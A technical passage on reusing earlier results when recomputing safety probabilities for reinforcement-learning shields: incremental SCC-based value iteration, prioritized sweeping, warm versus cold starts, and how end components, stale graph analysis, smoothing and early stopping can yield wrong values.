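Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on models of three network protocols. Zeroconf assigns addresses in a local network, consensus uses shared coin flips to reach agreement, and WLAN has two stations sending over one channel. In each model, they picked three states at random from those outside any end component and changed one distribution in each state. They halved every probability in the distribution except the last, which they set so that the probabilities still summed to 1. The table gives times in seconds for some of the models, with their size parameters in brackets.

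| Model | States | Ordinary value iteration | All SCCs, in order | Affected SCCs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroconf (4, 14) | 2,288,771 | 162 | 191 | 24.2 |
| Consensus (2, 12) | 24,678 | 68.1 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| Consensus (2, 16) | 32,486 | 146 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Consensus (3, 1) | 729,337 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Consensus (3, 3) | 2,259,817 | 297 | 30.9 | 14.0 |
| WLAN (5) | 1,295,218 | 3.7 | 16.4 | 0.9 |

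Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the incremental runs were always faster than solving all SCCs, but consensus (2, 16) took 11.2 seconds incrementally and 11.1 seconds when all SCCs were solved. The slightly smaller consensus (2, 12) took less than a hundredth of the time needed to solve all its SCCs. The difference probably comes from the positions of the three randomly chosen states, since a change near the end of the protocol affects nearly everything before it, while a change near the start affects very little. The paper gives only one incremental time per model (for a single thread), so it doesn't show how much the times vary with the choice of states.

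The times for the SCC methods exclude finding the SCCs, which took 27.4 seconds for Zeroconf (4, 14), longer than the incremental run. Excluding this time is fair when the model graph is fixed, because the program has to find the SCCs only once. But the program can then also store the result of graph precomputation, which took 1,606 of the 1,768 seconds in the original analysis of Zeroconf (4, 14). The speed-up for a shield should therefore be measured against the remaining 162 seconds of ordinary value iteration, which makes it about sevenfold. For WLAN (5) it is about fourfold, because solving that model SCC by SCC is slower than ordinary value iteration. For consensus (2, 16), solving the SCCs in order is enough to cut the time from 146 to 11.1 seconds, and reusing earlier results saves no further time.

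In a later overview, *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2014), Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 threads and a better order of updates within each SCC. The time for zeroconf (4, 14) fell from 14.1 to 1.9 seconds, and for consensus (2, 16) from 2.3 to 1.4. They also added a model of Mars rover flight software. The time for its largest version, which has almost three million states, fell from 14.9 to 2.6 seconds. They report an average speed-up of more than ten times, but the rounded times in their table give an average of about nine.

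### Why learning is a harder case

A learning agent changes many more than three states. Suppose the SCCs form one long chain and the changes are at random places in it. The program has to recompute everything upstream of the change nearest the end. With k changes, it keeps the old results for an average of 1/(k + 1) of the model, which is a quarter after three changes and about 1% after a hundred. It keeps more in models with many branches. But a batch of 1,000 episodes can alter the estimates in every state the agent visited, and the skip test never applies to an SCC that contains a changed state.

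The other difficulty is the size of the SCCs. If the agent can turn back, all the places it can move between belong to one SCC, and one new estimate anywhere in it marks them all for recomputation. Dai and colleagues measured the largest SCC in standard planning problems. In these problems the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, but the SCCs depend only on the model graph. The last two columns of the table are in seconds.

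| Problem | Reachable states | Largest SCC | Ordinary value iteration | Topological value iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tireworld, problem 5 | 671,687 | 23 | 33.88 | 2.26 |
| Elevator, problem 15 | 539,136 | 1,053 | 236.91 | 14.59 |
| Mountain car, 300 × 300 | 90,000 | 71,751 | 26.12 | 23.22 |
| Tireworld, problem 6 | 724,933 | 618,448 | 47.88 | 48.81 |
| Wet floor, 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 39,999 | 19.95 | 20.58 |
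| Blocksworld, problem 4 | 103,121 | 103,104 | 17.69 | 54.35 |

Wet floor is the closest to a shield's usual navigation model, and all but one of its states form a single SCC. The antlion and sinkholes grids in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues are probably similar. In crossroads, by contrast, the agent follows a road to its end, so each place on the road is likely to be its own SCC. Including a battery level or remaining mission time in the state also splits a model, since the agent can never return to a higher value. Even models of the same kind can differ completely, as the two Tireworld problems show, so it is worth computing the SCCs before designing a method that relies on them.

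Large SCCs sometimes split into smaller ones when the program removes actions that cannot be the best. Dai and colleagues keep a lower and an upper bound on every value and eliminate an action when its bounds show that another is better. In the mountain-car problem, this reduced the largest SCC from 71,751 states to one and the time from 23.22 to 2.35 seconds. In the wet-floor problem, the largest SCC still had 15,039 states.

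In the robot's model, if dashing were safe with probability 0.9, creeping would have the lower value 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.35 = 0.89 and could be eliminated. Without creeping, nothing leads from the ledge back to the corridor, so the loop is gone. A shield would still need the action value of creeping, but it can compute that at the end from the state values. New estimates may make an eliminated action the best one again, so the program has to repeat the elimination at every update.

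For a fixed policy, a program can reuse work even inside an SCC. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, remove states one at a time and connect each removed state's predecessors directly to its successors, with adjusted probabilities. They start with the states that will not change and store the result, so after a change they redo only the rest. If the robot always creeps, removing the corridor leaves a ledge that leads back to itself with probability 0.6 and to the dock with probability 0.35. The probability of docking is then 0.35/(1 − 0.6) = 0.875. New data about the ledge change these numbers, but the corridor doesn't have to be removed again. The method can also handle changes to the model graph. It doesn't choose between actions, so a shield could use it only to evaluate a policy found by another method.

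### Following a change until it fades

Inside a large SCC, a program can still skip states whose successors' values have not changed. In Algorithm 3 of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the program lists the states whose value rose by at least δ in each pass. In the next pass, it updates only their predecessors and considers only actions that can lead to a listed state. The published pseudocode then replaces the predecessor's value with the best value among these actions, so an implementation should keep the old value if it is higher.

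The algorithm checks only for increases in the values. This is enough when the values start at 0, because they can then only rise. If they start from old values that are too high, they would have to fall, and the program would stop without propagating the decreases.

In *Prioritized Sweeping*, Moore and Atkeson (1993) follow changes in both directions. Their program keeps a priority queue of states and updates it after every observation.

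1. Put the state in which the agent made the observation at the top of the queue.
2. Take the state with the highest priority, recompute its value and note by how much it changed.
3. For each predecessor, multiply this change by the probability of moving from the predecessor to the state. The product is the predecessor's new priority, unless it already has a higher one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the time for this observation is up.

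In the robot example, suppose creeping becomes 0.01 more likely to reach the dock and 0.01 less likely to reach the pit. The ledge's value first rises from 0.875 to 0.885. The corridor always leads to the ledge, so its value also rises by 0.01. Creeping returns to the corridor with probability 0.6, so the ledge's value next rises by 0.006, then by 0.0036, and so on towards 0.9. After 19 trips round the loop, the changes are below 10⁻⁶. With a return probability of 0.99, each trip would reduce the change by only 1%, and the program would need far more updates. Many planning problems have a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less and shrinks a change at every step. Safety probabilities are not discounted, so a change fades only where a state has other possible successors or a better action.

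In a shorter conference paper, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson tested prioritized sweeping on ten random systems, each with 500 states and no actions. The program had to learn the probability of ending in one kind of final state rather than another, which is much like a safety probability. They compared prioritized sweeping with solving all the equations after every observation, starting from the previous estimates. After 100,000 observations, both methods had a root-mean-square error of 0.024. After 300 seconds, the error was 0.021 with prioritized sweeping and 0.23 with the full solution, which was so slow that in one run it had processed only about 1,000 observations by then. This supports change-driven updating when data arrive one observation at a time. After a large batch, many states would enter the queue at once, and the advantage would be smaller.

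Managing the queue also takes time. Wingate and Seppi (2005), in *Prioritization Methods for Accelerating MDP Solvers*, found a problem on which a prioritized method made far fewer updates than ordinary value iteration but took much longer. Queueing groups of 200 states instead of single states cut the time by two orders of magnitude. They also note that ordinary value iteration has a very good update order when nearly every state leads to nearly every other. For a shield, these findings suggest using SCCs as the groups where they are small and dividing large ones into regions.

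van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, reduce the cost of each update. When the value of a successor s′ changes, they add T(s, a, s′) times the change to Q(s, a) instead of computing the whole sum again. When the agent makes a new observation, they average it in. For a safety probability, their rule becomes

new Q(s, a) = ((N − 1) · old Q(s, a) + V(s′)) / N,

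where N is the number of observations including the new one. For the action "cross", with a value of 0.96 after 100 crossings, one accident lowers the value to 0.9505 and a second to 0.941, at which point a shield that requires 0.95 blocks it. The method suits shields because it keeps the action values up to date as it goes. It also avoids the accumulated error of the skip test. A state's priority depends on how far its action values have moved since the program last updated the state's own value, so many small changes eventually count as a large one.

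Prioritized sweeping had been in use for 15 years before Li and Littman (2008), in *Prioritized Sweeping Converges to the Optimal Value Function*, gave what they believe was the first formal proof that it converges to the optimal values. They did not address how fast it converges. Prioritized sweeping can get stuck at a spurious solution when used as a warm start if end components remain in the model.

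## Starting value iteration from the old values

Skipping unaffected states saves little when one SCC covers most of the model and a batch of new data changes many of its distributions. Value iteration can still start from the old values. If the robot's safety probability was 0.875 before the new data arrived, it is probably still close to that, and starting at 0.875 may take fewer updates than starting at 1.

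For unbounded safety probabilities, a warm start has four steps.

1. Build the new model, and redo the graph precomputation if the model graph has changed.
2. Set the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1 to that value and hold them there.
3. Give every other state its old value, or 1 if it is new.
4. Repeat the Bellman update on the new model until the values hardly change.

A cold start differs only in step 3, where it gives all the unsettled states the value 1.

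### When a warm start reaches the right values

If the new model's Bellman equations have only one solution, value iteration started from the old values converges to it, however inaccurate they are. The proof compares three runs on the new model, in which the unsettled states start at 0, at their old values and at 1. Values can only rise in the run from 0 and only fall in the run from 1, so both runs converge, and both limits solve the Bellman equations. Since the old values lie between 0 and 1 and the Bellman update preserves order, the run from the old values stays between the other two after every update. When the solution is unique, the other two runs both converge to it, so the run between them does too.

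If the equations have several solutions, the run from 1 still converges to the true safety probabilities. Like that run, a warm start that begins at or above the true values can't fall below them. It also can't rise above the run from 1, so it converges to the true values too. The old values are such a start when the update raises no safety probability, for instance when every changed estimate moves probability from other states to the pit. A start that is too low in some state may never reach the true values, which would leave the shield stricter than necessary.

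The same split appears in continuous systems. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes a safety value for every position and velocity of a vehicle under the worst possible disturbance. The paper proves that a warm start at or above the true values converges to them exactly, and that any other start gives a conservative result.

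For maximal safety, graph precomputation on the new model ensures that the Bellman equations have only one solution, so value iteration can start from any values. The precomputation fixes the value of every state in an end component without bad states at 1, so the remaining states contain no end component. Under any policy, the process therefore has a positive probability of leaving the remaining states within n steps, where n is the number of those states.

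At any state, two solutions differ by at most the average difference at the successors under some action, and at settled states they are equal. After n steps, part of the average falls on settled states, so if the largest difference were positive, it would have to be smaller than itself. The largest difference is therefore zero.

The argument holds only if the settled states are those of the new model. If the robot slips from the dock into the pit for the first time, the dock is no longer certain to be safe, so the program must stop holding its value at 1. For the maximal probability of reaching a target, the program also has to merge end components, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues do.

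*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke et al., 2025) studies value iteration on a model that changes between updates. Its results imply that, if the model has no end components, a program can make a single Bellman update after each new estimate and always continue from the latest values. The values converge to the true values if the estimates converge to the true probabilities.

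### How many updates it saves

A second robot patrols a loop. On each round it returns to the start of the loop with probability 0.99, reaches its dock with probability 0.0095 and falls into the pit with probability 0.0005. It has no choice of action, so its probability V of eventually reaching the dock satisfies V = 0.99V + 0.0095, which gives V = 0.95. Each update multiplies the error by 0.99.

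In general, if every update multiplies the error by a factor λ below 1, getting from a starting error e down to ε takes about

ln(e/ε) / ln(1/λ) updates.

For λ = 0.99, this gives:

| Starting error e | Updates until the error is 0.001 | Updates until the error is 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.15 | 499 | 1,186 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 1,077 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 917 |

Starting at an error of 0.01 instead of 1 saves 458 updates, whether the program needs three decimal places or six. That is two thirds of the updates for three places and one third for six, so the saving is proportionally larger when a rough answer is enough.

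A cold start at 1 is often closer than that comparison suggests. Its error in each state is one minus the safety probability, so it is 0.05 for the patrolling robot. Old values with an error of 0.01 would save 160 of 1,077 updates, or 15%. The largest error is close to 1 only if the model contains a state from which the system is very unlikely to stay safe, but one such state is enough.

The factor λ also affects how far off the old values can be. Let η again be the largest change in any distribution. The first update from the old values changes them by at most η, the second by at most λη, the third by at most λ²η, and so on. The old values are therefore off by at most η + λη + λ²η + … = η/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.99, this is 100η, so η must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a starting error of at most 0.01. When λ is close to 1, value iteration is slow and there are more updates to save, but a small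 change in the data can also move the values further.

In a real model, λ is usually unknown. Planning problems with a discount factor γ have λ ≤ γ, and *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis, 2024) proves that convergence can be even faster if the best policy is unique and keeps all states connected. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bellman update is not a contraction without discounting, so one update may not reduce the largest error at all. For example, when the first robot's iteration starts from 1, the corridor still has the value 1 after the first update. The error there shrinks by 40% every two updates, so λ averages about 0.77.

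Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound that holds for every model with a single solution. If n is the number of states and δ the smallest positive probability, then after n·i updates the error is at most (1 − δⁿ)ⁱ times the starting error. The number of updates needed under this bound therefore again depends only logarithmically on the starting error. The bound is far too pessimistic for predicting running times. For the corridor and the ledge, with n = 2 and δ = 0.05, a bound of this form guarantees that the error falls by 0.25% every two updates, while it actually falls by 40%. A program can estimate λ better from how quickly the changes shrank in the previous round.

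Value iteration can converge extremely slowly even on very small models. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an example in which PRISM and Storm each needed roughly 300,000 iterations to compute a probability of 0.75 with a guaranteed error below 10⁻⁶. By the logarithmic estimate, starting a hundred times closer to the true values would have saved about 100,000 of those iterations.

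### When a cold start is faster

Suppose that in its first 1,000 rounds the patrolling robot returned to the start 990 times, docked 8 times and fell twice. The estimated safety probability is 8/10 = 0.8. After 10,000 rounds the totals are 9,900 returns, 95 dockings and 5 falls, which gives the probabilities above and a safety probability of 0.95. The safety probability has risen by 0.15, although no estimated transition probability has changed by more than 0.0015.

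| | Starting value | Error | After 100 updates | After 500 updates | Updates until the error is 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold start | 1 | 0.05 | 0.968 | 0.9503 | 1,077 |
| Warm start | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.895 | 0.9490 | 1,186 |

The cold start needs 109 fewer updates because its initial value of 1 is closer to 0.95 than the old value is. A cold start is most likely to be faster in the first rounds of learning, especially if the program assumes the worst case within wide intervals. For example, the values behind the very cautious first shield of Brorholt and colleagues would be a poor start for the next one. The warm start still has the advantage that its unfinished values are too low, while those of the cold start are too high.

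One trial update from each starting point gives a rough idea of which is better. The patrolling robot's value changes by 0.0005 when it starts at 1 and by 0.0015 when it starts at 0.8, and these changes are in the same ratio as the errors. The comparison is less reliable in a larger model, because a small change can mean either a small error or slow convergence.

A warm start can also save almost no updates even when the old values are accurate nearly everywhere. Suppose the model has another region where each update halves the error, and the new data concern only the patrol loop. The old values in the other region are exact, but a cold start would bring the error there below 10⁻⁶ within 20 updates. The patrol loop still needs about a thousand. The saving therefore depends on the error of the old values in the slowest region, and slow regions are also where new data change the values most.

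Distance can also cancel the benefit of starting from the old values. On a one-way road of 100 cells, each update carries a change back one cell, so if the estimate for the last cell changes, the first cell gets its correct value only after 100 updates, as with a cold start. The program can finish sooner only if the change becomes too small to matter before it reaches the first cell.

Old values are often too high in some states and too low in others. The first robot's corridor and ledge both have a true value of 0.875. If the corridor starts at 0.8 and the ledge at 0.95, the ledge's next values are 0.83, 0.92, 0.848 and 0.902, alternately too low and too high. From a cold start at 1, every intermediate value is an upper bound on the true one, and some stopping rules depend on having such bounds. Interval iteration runs from one start below the true values and another above them, and stops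 when the two results are close enough. A mixed start can't serve as either, so a program that uses such a rule needs old bounds that are still valid or has to begin again from 0 and 1.

### How the update order changes the effect of the start

In the runs so far, each pass computed all new values from those of the previous pass. Gauss-Seidel iteration uses each new value as soon as it is computed. The convergence proofs also work for this method, because updating a single state also preserves order and leaves solutions unchanged. With Gauss-Seidel iteration, the first robot's iteration from 1 takes 23 passes instead of 46 to bring the error below 10⁻⁶.

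But Gauss-Seidel iteration also ignores some of the starting values. If the program updates the ledge before the corridor, it overwrites the ledge's old value without ever having used it, and only the corridor's old value matters. In the opposite order, only the ledge's matters. With the mixed start of 0.8 and 0.95, this decides from which side the iteration approaches 0.875:

| Order within each pass | Ledge after pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
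| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledge, then corridor | 0.83 | 0.848 | 0.8588 |
| Corridor, then ledge | 0.92 | 0.902 | 0.8912 |

On the one-way road, a program that updates the cells from the end to the beginning needs only one pass and uses none of the old values. A good update order and good starting values can therefore partly substitute for each other. In models with long loops, such as consensus, Gauss-Seidel iteration still needs many passes, so better starting values could also help.

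Updating states in a random order seems to do little harm. In *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions*, Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 randomly generated 30-state games, in which one player tries to raise the expected reward and the other to lower it. Their program estimated the probabilities from samples and kept its values as the estimates changed. Updating one randomly chosen state 30 times worked almost as well as updating all 30 states once, and it gave the program intermediate results to use. The order didn't depend on which estimates had changed, so the test doesn't show how much a better-informed order could gain.

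### Measured comparisons

No one seems to have published measurements comparing warm and cold starts for shields. The closest experiment for re-estimated models without discounting is in the 2025 paper by Baldan and colleagues. They generated 100 random models with 50 states, half of them with a choice of actions and half with end components. As the estimates improved, one program continued from its latest values, making one update per new model, while the other restarted from 0 on the current model.

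Restarting gave a slightly smaller error on average, but its results depended more on the latest estimates, so the error jumped whenever these were poor. Continuing smoothed out these jumps. In a separate timing test on models with 6 to 50 states, continuing through 1,000 successive models took about as long as a single run from 0 on the last one. Restarting every 100 or 50 models took clearly longer. Under the paper's rule, a restart at model n makes about n updates, so these restarts add up to roughly 5,500 or 10,500 updates, compared with 1,000 for continuing.

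These results give little information about how many updates a warm start saves on a slow model. The error comparison included only models on which ordinary value iteration with the exact probabilities stopped in under 1,000 steps. Both programs also followed a fixed schedule of updates instead of stopping when they reached a given precision.

The program that continued from the old values used "dampened" iteration rather than a plain warm start. Dampened iteration multiplies the result of the n-th update by 1 − 1/n. This lowers values that are too high, so the iteration can't get stuck at a spurious solution in an end component. The 2026 paper by Baldan and colleagues extends the proof to models in which the policy minimises the value, which covers the minimal risk that a shield needs.

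For a shield, however, dampening would slow convergence without any benefit. If a program applies it to the patrolling robot's risk, whose true value is 0.05, the result after n updates is about 0.05 − 5/n. After 1,000 updates it is 0.045, a tenth too low, and reducing the error to 10⁻⁶ takes about five million updates. Plain iteration from a safety value of 1 reaches the same error in 1,077. Graph precomputation already removes the spurious solutions for maximal safety that dampening would correct.

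Herbert and colleagues report a direct speed-up, though for continuous systems. In one example, the mass and disturbances of a ten-dimensional quadcopter model change, so the program must compute its safe region again. In their examples, warm starts were 1.6 times as fast as standard starts and 6.2 times as fast as a method that uses a discount factor to make the result independent of the start. Herbert and colleagues had not tuned the discount factor, but the result fits the calculation for dampening, in that removing the effect of a bad start can take more time than the start saves.

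Keeping the values up to date can also reduce the amount of data a program needs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating reachability probabilities in an unknown MDP. The first repeatedly collects a batch of samples, computes intervals for the transition probabilities and solves the resulting model. The second refines its values during sampling and uses them to choose the next actions. With the same standard type of confidence interval, the second needed about a third as many samples on average. Part of the gain may come from the different way it divides the permitted error probability among its estimates. The comparison counts samples rather than Bellman updates because, in practice, collecting data usually takes more resources than analysing it.

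## How reused values give wrong answers

A warm start reaches the right values if the new model's Bellman equations have only one solution and the program runs enough updates to get close to it. If either condition fails, the values can stop changing while they are still wrong, and the program returns them as final. The shield then either blocks too much or allows dangerous actions.

### Old values trapped in an end component

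Suppose a shield requires the robot to reach a goal, as in the work of Galesloot and colleagues. In state s the robot can only move to t. In t it can go back to s or take an exit, which leads to the goal with probability p and into the pit otherwise. The probabilities of reaching the goal satisfy

V(s) = V(t) and V(t) = max(V(s), p).

With p = 0.9, both values are 0.9. New data then lower p to 0.5, so both values should fall to 0.5.

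| Updates | Warm start: s, t | Cold start from 0: s, t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The warm start stays at 0.9. Going back to s still seems to be worth 0.9, but s has that value only because it leads to t. The equations hold whenever both states have the same value from 0.5 to 1, so the first update changes nothing and the program stops.

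This error is unsafe. With θ = 0.15, the shield requires a value of at least 0.85, so it lets the robot enter the pair even though the real chance of reaching the goal from there is 0.5. Inside the pair, the shield blocks the exit, whose value is computed directly from the new p, but allows "back", which has a value of 0.9. A robot that follows this shield moves between s and t forever.

A rise in p causes no such problem. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the first update raises t to 0.9 and the second raises s. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) note in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that value iteration for reachability converges to the true values from any starting values at or below them.

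If an interrupted run had left s at 0.9 and t at 0.5, the two values would swap at every update and the iteration would never stop. Gauss-Seidel iteration would give both states 0.5 if it updated s first and 0.9 if it updated t first. Baldan and colleagues saw a similar endless loop when they started plain value iteration from values that were too high in an end component of three states.

Starting the first round from 0 can still give a wrong answer, because an early estimate may be too high. In a test with two variables, Baldan and colleagues started from 0 and reused the values as the estimates improved. One variable ended at about 0.95, although its true value was 0.75.

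*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) explains that the greatest and least solutions of the equations differ if and only if the model has end components among the states whose values the program has not already fixed. When the policy maximises the probability of reaching a target, giving all states of an end component the same value above the true one can produce another solution. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise treats end components as the only reason bounds on the values fail to converge.

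For maximal reachability, graph precomputation alone does not remove these extra solutions. Haddad and Monmege show this in *Reachability in MDPs* with a pair of states much like s and t. Their true maximal probability is 0.5, so precomputation, which finds only states with probability 0 or 1, does not settle their values, and the value 1 also solves the equations. Haddad and Monmege also say that a theorem on this point in the textbook *Principles of Model Checking* is wrong.

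Since the true reachability probabilities are the least solution, every other solution is too high. If the target is the goal, the program overestimates the chance of success and the shield is unsafe. If the target is the pit, it overestimates the risk and the shield is too cautious.

Suppose a shield only has to keep the robot out of bad states such as the pit, and in one state the robot can "stay" or "leave". Leaving is safe with probability 0.6. In the old data, staying kept the robot in place with probability 0.9, moved it to the dock with probability 0.08 and dropped it into the pit with probability 0.02, which gives a safety probability of 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. Then someone repairs the floor, the system discards the old data, and in the new data staying always keeps the robot in place. The equation is now V = max(V, 0.6). A warm start keeps 0.8, but the true value is 1 because the robot can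 stay forever. A shield that requires 0.85 would therefore block both actions.

For pure safety the cure is to run graph precomputation on the new model, which fixes this state at 1 before the iteration starts. For a shield with a goal, there are several options:

- A cold start from 0 always converges to the right values, but it discards all the old ones.
- Merging s and t into one state leaves only the exit, so V = p after one update from any start. The merged structure depends only on the model graph, so the program can store it for as long as the graph stays the same. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that merging takes more memory than graph precomputation, because it changes the model.
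- The program can leave the model as it is and, after each update, set every state in an end component to the value of the best action that may leave it. Azeem and colleagues describe a version of this for two-player games, called deflating, where merging doesn't work because the states of an end component can have different values.
- Dampened iteration also gets out of the trap, but slowly. If the program has made 1,000 updates before p changes, it needs about 800 more to bring 0.9 down to 0.5.

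Dampening can fail if the program applies it unevenly. Baldan and colleagues (2026) give an example with two states that start at 1 and each take the larger of the two states' values. At every update, the program dampens one state strongly and the other weakly, then swaps them for the next update. Both states keep copying the weakly dampened value, so the larger value never falls below 0.5, although the true value is 0. A program that updates states one at a time therefore has to keep returning to all of them at reasonably regular intervals.

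### A stale set of certainly safe states

Suppose the robot has tried "stay" 500 times and never slipped. The model graph then contains no transition from "stay" to the pit, and graph precomputation fixes the state's value at 1. On the next try the robot slips into the pit. The estimated probability of slipping is now 1/501, or about 0.002.

The new equation is V = max(500/501 · V, 0.6), and its only solution is 0.6. A robot that stayed forever would certainly slip eventually, so the safest policy is to leave at once. If the program reuses the old graph analysis, it keeps the state's value at 1 and never applies this equation.

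| | New graph analysis | Old graph analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the state | 0.6 | 1 |
| Action value of "stay" | 0.599 | 0.998 |
| Action value of "leave" | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With θ = 0.15, the shield should treat both actions as too dangerous and use its fallback. With the old analysis, it still allows "stay" and also lets the robot enter this state from other states. This error is unsafe, and further updates can't correct it because the program holds the value fixed.

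If the program used 1 only as a starting value and let it change, the value would reach 0.6 after 256 updates, provided the stopping rule was strict enough. The first update lowers the value by slightly less than 0.002, so a program that stopped at changes below 0.002 would return 0.998.

Checking whether the graph analysis is out of date takes almost no time. The program keeps a count for each transition. The graph gains an edge only when a count rises from 0 to 1, and loses one only if the program discards data.

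When a new edge adds a possible outcome to an existing action, the set of certainly safe states can only shrink, so the program can also reuse the old set as its starting point instead of starting from all good states. It then removes states until each remaining one has an action that is certain to lead back into the set. If an edge disappears or a new action becomes available, the set may grow, and the program must start from all good states again.

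The states fixed at 0 need a new analysis in either case. A new edge may give one of them a path to safety, and a program that kept it at 0 would then be too cautious. A new edge may also make a safe state unsafe, and that may have been the only safe state that others could reach.

Even an up-to-date analysis depends on what the robot has seen. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* takes a statistical approach when the algorithm has only limited information about the model. If a run stays in a region for long enough, the region is an end component with high probability. For the robot, 500 tries without a slip show with 95% confidence only that the probability of slipping is below about 0.6%. At 0.6% per step, a robot that tried to stay for 100 steps would fall into the pit with probability 0.45.

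### When the correct value jumps

Redoing the graph analysis gives the right value for the new estimates, but even a tiny change in the estimates can move that value far from the old one. If the robot can only stay, its safety probability is 1 when it never slips and 0 when it slips with any positive probability, even one in a billion. If it also has the action "leave", the same change lowers the value from 1 to 0.6.

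Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses the same kind of two-state loop to show that values can jump when the model graph changes. He also proves that they can't jump when it stays the same. If no positive probability grows or shrinks by more than a factor of 1 + r, and the model has n states, the values change by at most

(1 + r)²ⁿ − 1.

For 10 states and r = 0.002, the bound is 0.041. It guarantees continuity but rarely helps decide whether to skip a recomputation. For the 1,665 states of the aircraft model used by Brorholt and colleagues, it guarantees a change below 0.01 only if r is at most about three millionths. For the patrolling robot, whose estimated probability of falling shrank to a quarter, the bound is far above 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

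Even without a jump, a value can change much more than the transition probabilities do. In another of Chatterjee's examples, a process starts in the middle of a line of 21 states and moves left or right until it reaches an end. If the probability of moving left at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the probability of reaching the left end rises from 0.5 to about 0.51, an increase about ten times as large.

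Knowing the real model graph in advance prevents jumps only if every transition in it has a positive estimated probability. Suppose the designers know that the robot may slip, but it hasn't yet done so. Graph precomputation on the known graph then doesn't fix the state's value at 1. If the program estimates the probability of slipping as 0, the equation is V = max(V, 0.6), and a warm start can again get stuck anywhere from 0.6 to 1. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes a corresponding assumption, called constant support, for models with uncertain probabilities. The environment may change the probabilities but not which of them are zero, so it can't affect which end components exist under a given policy.

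Smoothing is a common way to avoid zero estimates. The program adds a small count to each transition, as if the robot had already seen it. If it also does this for impossible transitions, the unbounded safety probability of every good state becomes 0. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that once every transition between two states has positive probability, every policy reaches the target with probability 1. Here the target is the pit, and even the dock now leads to it.

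More data does not correct this. If the program adds one imaginary slip to n real observations of a floor on which nobody can slip, it estimates the probability of a slip as 1/(n + 1). This estimate approaches 0 as n grows, but for every n the program computes a safety probability of 0 for a robot that can only stay on that floor. Baldan and colleagues open with an equation of this form, in which the solution is 1 for every approximation and 0 for the limit.

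Plain counts don't have this problem, because the robot never observes an impossible transition. Baldan and colleagues use this to prove that the values of the estimated models converge to the true ones. Each real transition can change the graph only once, when the robot first sees it. Until then, the shield may be unsafe. For example, if the true probability of slipping is 0.001, the robot has a 0.61 chance of seeing no slip in 500 tries.

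The table shows the value of the state with "stay" and "leave" after 500 tries without a slip, unless it states otherwise.

| Method | Estimated probability of slipping | Safety probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain counts | 0 | 1 |
| Plain counts, after one slip on the next try | 1/501 | 0.6 |
| Known graph without slipping | 0 | 1 |
| Known graph with slipping, one imaginary slip | 1/501 | 0.6 |
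| Smoothing of all transitions in the model | positive | 0 |

The safest fix is to smooth only the transitions that the designers consider possible, and to redo the graph analysis whenever that set of transitions changes. A fixed look-ahead also removes the jump. If the estimated slip probability is 1/501 per step, staying is safe with probability 0.98 over 10 steps and 0.82 over 100 steps.

### Stopping too early

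The program can return a wrong value even if the equations have one solution and the graph analysis is up to date. Suppose the robot is stuck in a place from which, at each step, it gets to the dock with probability δ and falls into the pit with probability δ, where δ = 10⁻⁷. Otherwise it stays where it is. Its risk R of ending in the pit satisfies

R = (1 − 2δ)R + δ,

so R = 0.5. Under the previous estimates, the probabilities were 1.8 · 10⁻⁷ for the dock and 0.2 · 10⁻⁷ for the pit, which gave a risk of 0.1.

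Many programs iterate on the risk and stop when no value changes by more than a millionth of itself. With a warm start at 0.1, the first update adds 8 · 10⁻⁸, or 0.8 millionths of the value, so the program stops at once and returns 0.1. The shield then uses 0.9 as the robot's safety probability, although the true value is 0.5.

| Start | Stopping rule | Updates | Computed risk (true value 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
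| Old value 0.1 | relative change below 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | relative change below 10⁻⁶ | about 912,000 | 0.083 |
| 0 | the same, with a limit of 10,000 updates | 10,000, then an error message | 0.001 |
| 0 | absolute change below 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000001 |

The cold start doesn't find the right value either. But with a relative test and a limit of 10,000 updates, which is PRISM's default, the user at least gets a message that the iteration has not converged. The warm start passes the same test immediately, so this message never appears.

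If the program iterated on the safety probability instead of the risk, it would stop too early even from a cold start. The first update from 1 changes the value by only 10⁻⁷, so the relative test passes and the program returns a safety probability of 0.9999999.

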